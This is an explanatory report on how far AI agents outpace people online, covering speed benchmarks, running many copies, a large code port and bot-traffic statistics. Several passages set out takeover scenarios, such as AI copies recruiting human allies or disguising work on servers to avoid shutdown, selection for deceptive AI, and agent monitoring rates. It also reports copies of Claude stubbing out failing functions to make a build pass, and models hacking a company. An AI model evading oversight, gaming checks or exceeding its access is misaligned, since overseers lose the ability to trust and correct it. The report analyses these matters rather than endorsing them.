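# How far AI agents outdo people on digital networks, and what still depends on people

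## What the claim says and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with software tools for searching, sending messages, running code or placing orders. Several writers argue that agents are better suited to computer networks than people are. The strong form of the argument is that money, computing power and influence will all tend to pass from people to machines, because so much of each now moves through networks. A small purchase shows how this is supposed to work and where it still needs people.

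Suppose a repair workshop needs a drain pump for a dishwasher, and four online shops sell the part. If the owner buys it herself, she opens four web pages, each a human interface (a screen, page or app designed for a person to read and operate). She looks for the price, finds that one shop shows its delivery charge only at the checkout, compares the offers, types in her card number and confirms the payment on her phone.

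Or she can give the errand to an agent. She is then its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent does not need the shops' pages if the shops offer an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. The AI model inside the agent produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool, here a price lookup, and supplies the details, here a part number. An ordinary program around the model sends the request to the shop and passes the result back. Programs from different makers can exchange such messages because they follow a protocol, a shared set of rules. The agent can send four requests at once. The answers return as a few lines of text, which the model reads as tokens, units that are often only part of a word. The owner pays for the agent's work by the token.

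The owner still set the goal, provided the card and delivery address, and later fitted the pump herself. If one of the four shops has no API, the agent has to use its web page much as she would. Another shop may block programs altogether.

### Four premises and two further conditions

The claim rests on four premises:

- speed: agents read, decide and act faster than people
- copying: anyone with the agent's files and enough hardware can run many identical copies
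- direct connection: agents exchange data with services without a screen or keyboard in between
- reach: someone who can act only through networks can still get at much of the world's money, computing power and influence.

The conclusion depends on speed, copying, direct connection and reach. If agents were no faster than people, people could still compete for scarce things, such as an underpriced share or the last pump in stock. If agents could not be copied, a single fast agent would produce little compared with an economy. Without direct connection, an agent would spend its time waiting for pages to load and looking for buttons. If the premise about reach is false, agents could be superb at moving messages without changing who controls land, factories and public office. Speed and copying can partly substitute for each other, since enough slow workers can also get a lot done, but direct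 connection and reach have no such substitute.

Even together, the four do not establish the conclusion, which also requires that services let agents in and that agents can keep what they gain. Being fast or numerous guarantees neither. For example, the shop can refuse the agent's order, and if the agent finds the pump for twelve euros less, the workshop keeps the savings.

### Finance and bureaucracy as a habitat

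The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues mainly that AI will reach widely into human institutions. In 2024 he told Bruce Edwards, in an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*, that people cooperate in huge numbers because shared stories lead them to trust strangers. He considers money the most successful of these stories. A banknote is useless in itself and buys bread only because everybody believes it will. He expected AI to make financial decisions and devise new financial instruments, some perhaps too complex for any person to understand or any regulator to police. Speaking to Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he extended the point beyond finance to AIs in banks, companies and universities deciding who gets a loan, a job or a place.

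Harari gave the argument its fullest form in the 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford. He starts from the objection that a chess program beats every human player but can do nothing away from the board, and nothing at all without power stations that people built. He answers, in Sina's slightly shortened Chinese text of the lecture, *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026), that every known intelligence depends on a niche that something else made. A person on Mars is as helpless as a chess program in a jungle. Over thousands of years people have filled the earth with words, data and procedure, an environment they find tiring and oppressive but which Harari likens to oxygen for AI. *Wenn Maschinen die Bürokratie erben* (Stino, 2026) reports a grim side to the comparison, which is that when microbes first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, it poisoned most of the organisms then alive.

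In *'మనిషి గుట్టును' ఏఐ పట్టేసింది!*, a Telugu abridgement of the lecture, Harari explains how a thing with no body could gain power in such a niche. He gives the example of a lawyer who could not swing an axe but can have forests felled and cities built by moving documents. He adds that an AI can remember every law and every transaction of a bank, which no lawyer or accountant can do. Finance is next on his list because, as Stino reports, he regards it as purely data in and data out. As a precedent for what might follow, he cites the crisis of 2007–08, which he traces to collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans so complex that most supervisors could not regulate them effectively.

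Harari has since put dates on the prediction. Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'* quotes an interview in which he said that "For AI, bureaucracy is home" and that he expected people to understand the financial system of ten or twenty years from now about as well as cows understand today's. He also agreed with Elon Musk that money would be gone in ten years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of machines accumulating money, though he had already suggested to Edwards that wealth might come to mean holdings of information instead of dollars. In an interview with The Economist, which the Hindustan Times carried as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he described AI control of finance as close to inevitable.

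The argument explains well why a body matters less in a bank than in a forest, but it explains less well why control should pass from people to AI. Databases have held every transaction of a bank for decades without taking over banking, so memory cannot be decisive. A language model adds the ability to act on the records. If money is a shared belief, the people who give a currency its value by accepting it can also refuse to accept one, or refuse a contract they cannot read. In most of Harari's examples, the institution itself installs the AI, as when a bank appoints one to judge loans. He is describing owners who stop understanding their own institutions, which is different from machines becoming the owners.

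### A population that acts only over the internet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his argument mainly on the fact that AI systems can be copied. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he sets aside why AI systems would turn on people and considers what would happen if they did so together. He assumes only a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, not one with superhuman intellect, and he supposes that it arrives around 2036.

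Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained it already has the hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky uses Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" estimates of roughly 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, and 10^30 operations would run a little over 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts it at several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the same machines. He compares them to a vast, growing and highly skilled population on another planet that attacks civilisation using only an internet connection. He argues that we should worry about the AIs because we would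 worry about those people.

Cold Takes grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but it argues that the AIs might get around this. They could recruit human allies, by honest promises or by threats, and have them rent property and machines. Or they could appear to do ordinary work on a company's servers while using them for something else. A modest amount of safe hardware might be enough. Much of this answer depends on people, who would have to sign the leases in the first case and fail to check the logs in the second.

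Another objection to the estimate of numbers is that several hundred million remote workers would produce designs and plans, and a design becomes a product only after physical trials, regulatory approval and a sale. Organisations also struggle to absorb even a thousand new knowledge workers, because someone has to put their tasks in the right order and stop them from undoing each other's work, although better software might handle some of this. Governments that saw such a system coming would race to build or steal their own, so the first developer's monopoly might be short. These objections affect how fast the scenario would unfold and who would direct the copies. They weaken its conclusion less, because far fewer copies in the right places could also be dangerous.

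### Selection, and machines far beyond human ability

Harari and Karnofsky both leave the condition of admission rather open. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason to expect admission in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions once companies and armies compete by choosing among them. A firm that lets its agents act without waiting for approval may undercut one that does not, so the second firm loosens its rules as well. Hendrycks expects selfish and deceptive traits to be among those that help systems spread over many rounds of this competition, even if no system intends it. The argument's weak point is that customers do the selecting, at least at first, and they also drop products that cheat them, though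 how much protection this gives depends on whether they can detect the cheating.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a more powerful kind of system. They argue that developers grow AI models through training and do not design their goals, so a superhuman system would very probably pursue something its makers never chose. Such a system would need only an internet connection to act in the physical world, because people online will do physical work for pay. This version of the claim bears most directly on keeping the gains, since on their account no principal would be left to claim them. It is also the hardest to test with agents that buy pumps, because a poor result from a current agent is little evidence about a system that would outthink humanity, and a good result does not show that such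 a system is near.

### What digital intelligence has that brains lack

The most orderly list of the machines' advantages is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI might develop from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. It lists six properties that grow with more or better hardware in a way that brains cannot match. The right-hand column of the table below relates each property to the premises.

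| Advantage in Genewein and colleagues | What it consists of | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models take in several books within seconds | Speed, direct connection |
| Internal processing speed | More hardware makes reasoning quicker, or runs more of it side by side, even if returns diminish | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Models already memorise large parts of the internet | Speed, since less needs looking up |
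| Substrate independence | A system can move to another computer, possibly while it is running | Copying |
| Lossless replication | A copy has the same code and the same accumulated memory; operators can start, halt and restore it | Copying |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can exchange full records, and identical ones even the raw learning signal | Copying |

These statements are about digital intelligence in principle, and several have qualifications. High bandwidth allows fast action in the physical world only where suitable sensors and machinery exist. Records of another system's actions can also contain too little information to learn decision-making from, because an observer does not always see what caused a choice.

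Genewein and colleagues also concede that digital systems have some disadvantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with anything physical. They report Neil Lawrence's argument that low bandwidth has benefited people. A person can think far more than she can say or take in, which forces her to build deep models of the world and of other people, and to communicate in abstractions. A machine with high bandwidth isn't under this pressure and may never form such models or abstractions. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to pass on some human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

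No row of the table supports the claim about reach, and none covers whether agents are admitted or can keep what they gain. According to a footnote, AI's interfaces with the world and legal and regulatory constraints will both matter greatly, but forecasting them is outside the paper's scope. These interfaces and constraints account for most of the difficulty an agent faces at a shop's checkout.

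### Faster than whom, and for whom

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with people, but people's tools keep improving. Eventually, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. The definition therefore uses a fixed human standard. A superintelligence must reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

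Everyday claims about agents seldom specify what tools the person has, and the agent's lead depends on that. The lead is largest over an unaided person, such as the workshop owner with her four browser tabs, and much of it disappears when the person has software. The owner could have used a price-comparison site. A programmer could have written a short script that calls the same four APIs without an AI model, and the script would probably be quicker than the agent and cost less, since it uses no tokens. The agent is more flexible than the script, because it can still work when a shop lists the pump under a different part number, and nobody has to write a new program for the next errand.

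A separate question is who benefits. An agent that serves a principal may be a thousand times faster than any clerk, but its work enriches the principal. Only an agent acting for itself, meaning that it directs money or hardware to ends no principal set, would move wealth to machines in the way the strong claim says. It could do this without being conscious or wanting anything, for example by paying for its own servers out of its earnings after its owner had lost track of it. Harari describes a case between these two, in which a bank still owns the loans and collects the interest but no longer knows why its software lends to one customer and refuses another. Legally, that software serves the bank. Whether the bank still controls it depends on what its staff can check and whether they can overrule it.

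## How fast people and agents read, decide and act

People take in far more information than they can act on. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that our senses gather about 10^9 bits per second, while our behaviour amounts to only about 10. They consider this hundred-million-fold gap unexplained. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits settle a choice among 2^10, or 1,024.

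### The estimate of 10 bits per second

The figure of 10 bits per second is easiest to derive from typing. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 keystrokes per second. English is predictable (a "q" is almost always followed by a "u"), so each character carries only about one bit on average, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. Ten keystrokes per second at one bit each is about 10 bits per second.

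Other tasks give similar rates. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, cites Tommy Cherry, who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds in January 2023. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Cherry therefore processed about 5 bits per second over the whole attempt, or more if only the time he spent memorising the cube is counted. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article for the brain-implant company Paradromics, Angle puts the rates for a wide range of cognitive tasks at under 50 bits per second.

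The measure counts only what changes the result of the task. In the typist example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't count.

The main objection is to this narrow definition. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. His objection matters a good deal for claims about the brain but less for claims about networks, because an online order consists of conscious choices and keystrokes. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American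 that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit on conscious thought. Meister added that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would make the gap much smaller, and that nobody knows why people can manage only one.

Even so, the limit seldom slows people down online. Choosing one of four equally attractive shops takes two bits, and a 16-digit card number takes at most 53. At 10 bits per second, the workshop owner would finish both in under six seconds. Her purchase takes minutes because she also has to wait for pages to load, find each price and read the delivery terms, and hardly any of that reading changes what she orders.

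### The embodiment factor, and why tokens are not bits

Neil Lawrence describes the human bottleneck with a ratio he calls the embodiment factor. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system's internal processing capacity divided by the rate at which the system takes in and gives out information. The factor is high for people compared with machines. Zheng and Meister's figure of a hundred million is a different ratio, of sensory input to behavioural output.

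Lawrence credits this bottleneck with producing abstractions, which he counts as a strength. They are common in everyday talk. If the workshop owner tells a colleague that "the pump's gone on the Miele", he knows which machine she means, which part to order and probably which customer to ring. He understands her because each of them has a model of the workshop and of what the other already knows. A computer could send him the complete fault log instead.

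We can't tell from the embodiment factor who will finish a task first. A machine can have a low factor because it communicates quickly or computes little, and a faster processor on the same network connection would raise the factor.

Tokens per second are also a poor measure of who is faster. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second isn't necessarily working ten times as fast as a person at 10 bits per second, because the two figures count different things. The token count includes predictable words, abandoned plans and reasoning that never affects the outcome, while the human figure leaves out any thinking the person doesn't act on.

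AI agents can write a large amount of text when working on computer tasks that take a person few actions. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) tested two agents that operate desktop software, using 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks. One agent, GTA1, used OpenAI's o3 model as its planner. The planner wrote 10.29 million tokens, or about 264,000 per task. It drafts several possible actions at each step, and a second call picks one. A person needs an average of 3 to 13 clicks or keyboard entries for an OSWorld task, depending on the application.

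To compare speeds fairly, one has to give a person and an agent the same task and time both.

### Where an agent's time goes

A simple formula gives the approximate time an agent needs:

T = n × (observe + decide + act)

Here n is the number of steps. In each step, the agent gets the current state of the screen or service, calls a model to choose an action, and carries it out. If the principal wants to approve an order first, her response time is added to the total.

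Suppose the agent buys the drain pump on web pages in 24 steps, each taking half a second for a screenshot, six seconds for a model call and half a second for a click. The total is 24 × 7 = 168 seconds, of which the model calls take 144. If all four shops had APIs, the agent would need only two model calls, one to request the four prices together and another to read the replies and place the order. With half a second added for each exchange with the shops, the total would be 2 × 6.5 = 13 seconds.

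In this invented example, deciding takes most of the time on both routes. The API has little effect on how long each decision takes, and saves time mainly by reducing n, because one request replaces a series of clicks. A faster browser would help far less, because the agent would still need 144 seconds on the web pages even if screenshots and clicks took no time. With an API, the act term could become the largest only if the service responded slowly or the model decided very quickly.

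Abhyankar and colleagues measured how two AI agents spent their time when using human interfaces, and found that nearly all of it went on model calls. Screenshots and actions together took about 1% of the time for GTA1 and about 3% for Agent S2, which used GPT-4.1. Agent S2 spent 53% of its time planning and another 34% on "reflection", in which the model looks at a new screenshot to check whether the last action worked.

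The formula underestimates the time needed for long tasks, because the decide term grows as the task goes on. At each step, these agents send the model the history of all previous steps, including old screenshots. A late step could take three times as long as an early one. Language models read quickly, but rereading the whole history before every click wastes much of that advantage. Developers can reduce the waste by compressing the history or by storing the model's computation for the part it has already read.

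The observe term can also be large if the agent asks for more than a screenshot. Many programs can supply an accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers for blind people also use. Abhyankar and colleagues found that generating the tree took up to 26 seconds in some of the desktop applications they tested.

### Agents timed against people on human interfaces

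The early results were poor. Abhyankar and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2025, report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they say should take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds. Two other agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, both managed to create a user account with access to a single folder, but Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 took nearly twice as long.

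Agents take longest on some tasks because they repeat failed actions. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 reached its 100-step limit without succeeding. Its planner correctly chose to click on the list of search engines, but the smaller model that turns the plan into screen coordinates kept choosing the wrong part of the window. Loops like this used up 72 steps, and one of them lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

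To measure redundant steps, two graduate students worked out the shortest route they could find through each of the 369 tasks. Abhyankar and colleagues then scored 16 agents on their published records and concluded that the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They calculated this range indirectly, by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by efficiency scores of 15.6% and 9.6%, which also include a penalty for steps wasted on failed tasks. The 2025 version of the study gave a range of 1.4 to 2.7 times.

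In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) also counted steps. They work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and their own agent was among those tested. On 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date, the agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people. On 90 complex tasks, such as copying records between business applications, they took 1.2 to 2.1 times as many. The agents completed only 9–19% of the complex tasks, while people who had never used the applications completed 61%.

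The people in this test needed about two seconds per step on the simple tasks. An agent that takes twice as many steps would still keep up if each step took one second. A model call often takes longer than that, so redundant steps alone can't account for gaps of ten or twenty times.

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gaps in newer work. Its 113 tasks used office software, an image editor, a data-visualisation tool and a text editor with a deliberately unfamiliar layout. Human experts who had practised the tasks took 11 to 48 seconds on average, depending on the group of tasks. Existing agents, including one built on GPT-5, took "about 5× to 50×" as long. The group averages give a wider range, from about 3 to 71 times as long.

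But this mostly compares people who finished with agents that did not. Liu and colleagues timed every attempt, successful or not, and no existing agent completed more than 10% of any group of tasks. Failing agents often kept trying until they reached the 30-step limit. The ratio is useful to a waiting customer, but it is a poor estimate of how long a competent agent needs.

Liu and colleagues also built their own agent to reduce the delay. It explores each application in advance and stores the procedures that worked. A small model then writes a complete plan at the start of a task, although the agent still looks at the screen before each action. The agent gives up early if the task matches something it repeatedly failed to do during exploration. It averaged 27 to 44 seconds, close to the experts' times in several groups, and completed roughly a quarter to a third of the tasks. Most of the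 saving came from giving up early, as a version without that check took 61 to 91 seconds. These times exclude exploration, which can take a long time for a large application.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares times only on tasks that the agent solved, so failed attempts do not affect the comparison. The researchers, from Duke University and Amazon, built 2,910 small web tasks around 97 common page elements, such as menus, date pickers and sliders. One person performed each task twice, and the shorter attempt became the reference. These reference attempts averaged 4.8 seconds and 2.7 steps. Seven models then attempted the tasks within a limit of 20 steps.

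Guan and colleagues also varied the information the model received. In one arrangement it received only a screenshot and had to give coordinates for each click. In a second it also received the accessibility tree, and in a third it received a screenshot with numbered marks on the controls. A fourth used Browser-Use, a program that gives the model information from the page's code and lets it take up to four actions per turn. The table shows some of the combinations.

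| Model and what it worked from | Tasks solved | Person's mean time | Agent's mean time | Agent's time relative to person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, numbered marks | 74.7% | 3.9 s | 14.2 s | 3.7× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, accessibility tree | 77.7% | 4.1 s | 14.5 s | 3.6× |
| GPT-5.4, screenshot only | 83.8% | 4.2 s | 23.0 s | 5.5× |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Browser-Use | 95.2% | 4.6 s | 32.6 s | 7.1× |
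| GPT-5 mini, screenshot only | 48.9% | 3.3 s | 71.8 s | 21.5× |

The person's time varies because each agent solved a different set of tasks. Guan and colleagues call the combination in the first row the fastest. It has the shortest mean time, although the ratio in the second row is slightly lower. Gemini 3 Flash with Browser-Use solved the most tasks but took more than twice as long as the fastest combination, so a buyer may have to choose between a fast agent and one that solves more tasks.

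The median agent took no more steps than the person did when it used the accessibility tree or numbered marks. These agents were still about four to nine times slower, so most of that gap must come from the time each step takes. When GPT-5 mini worked from screenshots alone, it took longer per step than the person and, on average, 3.6 times as many steps.

Some failures involved movements that people make without thinking. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a bar to 42%. It found the right bar at once, but the scale was only about 100 pixels wide. After ever smaller corrections, the agent ran out of steps at about 28%. On nine types of page element, the agents succeeded less than 60% of the time, while people needed no more than two steps. Guan and colleagues found no type of element for which the reverse held.

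Guan and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a separate set of 912 harder tasks, using screenshots only. It solved 65.4% of them and took 67.4 seconds on average, 9.5 times as long as the person's 7.1 seconds. The test may understate what the model can do, because they did not use Anthropic's own computer-use software. None of these four studies includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, so their ratios may not apply to those models. A newer model could make better choices and still be slower if it reasoned for longer before each click.

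### Speed depends on the connection

On this evidence, the premise that agents read, decide and act faster than people is too broad. Agents take in large amounts of text faster, but the models that researchers have timed are slower at operating web pages and desktop programs. Results from Liu and colleagues' agent suggest that better models and planning may close much of the gap, but an agent that consults a large model before every click loses most of the advantage of running on a fast computer.

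The tasks also favour people to some extent, because most take a person seconds or a few minutes and involve little reading. If the workshop owner had to compare forty pages of warranty terms, an agent might well finish before her, even on the shops' ordinary web pages, because it would need few clicks and could read each document in seconds. None of the four studies tests this directly.

An API removes many of the steps, so the premise about speed depends partly on the one about direct connection. The researchers in these studies did not time agents working through a service's API, and the 13 seconds in the pump example are only an illustration. An API also helps ordinary software, which has no model to wait for. Trading programs reacted faster than people long before language models existed. A language-model agent is usually the wrong tool when the task is fixed in advance and milliseconds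 matter.

How much an agent's slowness matters depends on the task. If only one pump is left in stock, an agent that takes three minutes to order it will lose it to a customer who takes one minute. If the order only has to go out by the evening, the owner loses nothing by waiting and can repair another dishwasher in the meantime.

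## Running many copies at once, and what bot traffic measures

An agent that is slower than a person at every task can still finish more work in a day, because its owner can run many copies. Suppose a task takes a person two minutes and an agent five. The person finishes 30 tasks an hour and the agent 12. Three copies of the agent finish 36, more than the person, and a thousand finish 12,000, as many as 400 people. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait for any one result, which is still five minutes.

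At an assumed price of $0.50 a task, the thousand copies cost $6,000 an hour. The thirty tasks a person does in an hour would cost $15, so the agents are cheaper if that person costs the employer more than $15 an hour. This assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in four does, thirty finished tasks cost $60, plus the cost of finding the failures. The owner also needs enough work for a thousand copies, and a repair workshop that orders a few pumps a week would run out of tasks almost at once.

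### Limits on parallel work

Many jobs contain steps that have to wait for other steps. Copies can ask four shops for prices at the same time, but none can place the order until someone has compared the answers. Amdahl's law gives the effect. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among N copies and the rest can't, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a job can be split among copies, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one. A thousand copies finish it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can make it 10 times as fast. People often do the part that can't be split. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, human review of code has become the bottleneck, The Decoder reports.

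Services also set rate limits, which cap the number of requests they accept from one customer in a given period. If each copy sends ten requests to the same shop during a five-minute task, a thousand copies send 2,000 requests a minute. If the shop accepts only 600 a minute, that is enough for 300 copies, and the copies' owner gains nothing from running the other 700.

Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. A thousand clerks would misread a confusing delivery charge in different ways, and many would read it correctly, whereas a thousand copies of one agent may all get it wrong. Copies are also worse at catching each other's errors. Suppose one agent gets 5% of tasks wrong, and a second agent checks its work and misses 5% of errors. If the two fail independently, one task in 400 ends up wrong. If the checker instead misses every error the first agent makes, one in 20 does.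 Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they may receive different instructions and don't always give the same answer. However, a single corrected instruction can fix all the copies, which is not true of a thousand clerks.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large job that was unusually easy to divide into parts. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. By his own figures, he moved its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

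Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that give small tasks to copies of Claude and collect the results. Typically, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth fixed them. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or roughly 20 per copy.

The copies began to interfere with each other within two minutes. They shared one folder, and some used commands that set aside or erased unfinished changes, including those made by other copies. Giving each copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and split the copies among four folders. Later, one slow search command froze the disk for minutes.

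Sumner also found that the copies of Claude made the same mistake. When he asked for every part of the program to compile (be translated into a form that a computer can run), they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed such a comment, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

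He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 6,000 hours in total at 2,000 working hours each. Sixty-four copies working day and night for 11 days would have put in nearly 17,000 hours. The real total was probably lower, since the copies were not always busy, but the comparison suggests that each copy may have done less per hour than an engineer would have. The port was quick mainly because so many copies worked at once and through the night. It cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

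Few jobs can be checked this thoroughly. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so the copies could check for themselves whether the new code behaved like the old. Still, 19 known faults got past both the tests and the reviewers. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Human reviewers might have missed these too.

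There is some outside evidence that the port works. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new Bun runs inside it. He did not check the port's cost or how many copies of the agent worked on it. Sumner supervised the agents, watching the workflows for most of the 11 days and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

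### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Anthropic runs far more agents for its own research. In August 2026, about 30,000 were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to a company post cited in Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This figure is also self-reported. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key measurements.

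The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If they all came from the same platform, each agent averaged about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace is not especially fast, so the volume came from the number of agents.

People can look at very little of this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitoring program checks every action before the agent takes it and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second program picks out roughly 100,000 records a week for automated review, and staff see about 50 of them. The quality of the monitors therefore matters a great deal, especially since, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI's models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face that July.

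The number of agents running doesn't show how much they achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The estimate is uncertain. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic also removed a good deal from the published version, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell what holds the agents back. Doubling the pace of AI development is a large effect, but far smaller than one might expect from 30,000 additional researchers.

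### What counts as a bot

The claim that machines now outnumber people online comes mostly from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It handles about a fifth of internet traffic, according to Dagens PS's *Fler bottar än människor på nätet*. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed people for the first time. HotHardware's *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans* puts their share at 57.5% of requests.

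The share changes from day to day. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) gives about 56%, with a high of 62% in the preceding week. By September, Rzeczpospolita's *Maszyny zdominowały internet. Agentowa rewolucja AI zaśmieca sieć* reported nearly 60%, also from Cloudflare. The share varies even more by place. Hello Partner (2026) lists 92.8% for Gibraltar, 76.3% for Singapore and 72.4% for Ireland. These differences partly reflect where companies keep their servers, so they are poor evidence of how residents use the web.

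A bot is any program that sends requests to websites, whether or not it uses AI. Antena 3's *Solo 4 de cada 10 visitas a internet proceden de humanos* lists search engines' long-used indexing crawlers, monitoring systems, threat-detection tools, crawlers that collect text for training AI models, and agents that act for a person. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) mistakenly attributed all of the 57.4% in its report to "agentic bots". Prince said that growth in agent traffic had brought the crossover forward, but agents can speed up the growth of bot traffic without making up most of it.

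The security firm HUMAN Security sorts its traffic by the name a program gives, the network it comes from and its behaviour on the site. None of these is conclusive. A program can give a false name, and a shopping agent that fills in a form quickly may behave just like a fraudster's software.

### One errand, thousands of requests

An agent may send far more requests than a person to do the same errand, so bot traffic can overstate how much agents get done. *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows* (2026), an NBC News story reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888, suggests that a person might browse five websites before buying something, while an AI service might browse 5,000. These figures are an illustration rather than a measurement. If 99 people each did one errand with five requests and a single agent did one with 5,000, the agent would do 1% of the errands and send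 about 91% of the requests.

TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, predicted that bots could generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people. The same arithmetic makes this forecast less surprising. If agents send 5,000 requests per errand and people send five, the ratio reaches 1,000 when agents do half of all errands. People could still do the other half themselves, and the agents would be running errands for people.

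The count is also incomplete. Hello Partner specifies that the count covers requests for HTML, the code that makes up web pages. An agent that gets a price through an API usually receives plain data instead, so the count misses much of the traffic for which machines are best suited. Programs' share of all requests could well be higher than 57.5%.

Even a perfect count of page requests would not measure attention, spending or control. A crawler can fetch an article a hundred times without adding a reader, and a person can watch a two-hour film after opening one page. TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'* makes the point about money in its subheading: "Rounding errors don't spend money online". An agent can place an order, but it spends the money of the person or company it acts for. As for control, a site can refuse a bot's request, and the company that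 runs the bot can switch it off. Page requests also don't show how much of the writing online comes from machines.

### Agents' share of AI traffic

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) separates agents from other AI programs. It draws on more than a quadrillion interactions with the firm's customers in 2025. Automated traffic of all kinds grew by 23.5% that year and human traffic by 3.1%. The table breaks down the automated traffic related to AI.

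| Type of AI-driven traffic | What the program does | Share in December 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | Collect pages in bulk for training models | 74% | 136%, January to December |
| AI scrapers | Fetch current information, such as prices or news, for AI products | 24% | 597%, January to December |
| Agents and agentic browsers | Move through pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions | 1.7% | 7,851%, year over year |

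Agent traffic grew 7,851%, to about 80 times its earlier size, from what HUMAN Security calls a very low base. Agents still made up less than 2% of AI-driven traffic, which is only part of all automated traffic. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes Solomon, of HUMAN Security, as saying that agents produced about 2% of all the traffic the firm observed. That would be much more than 2% of AI-driven traffic, and the report does not support it.

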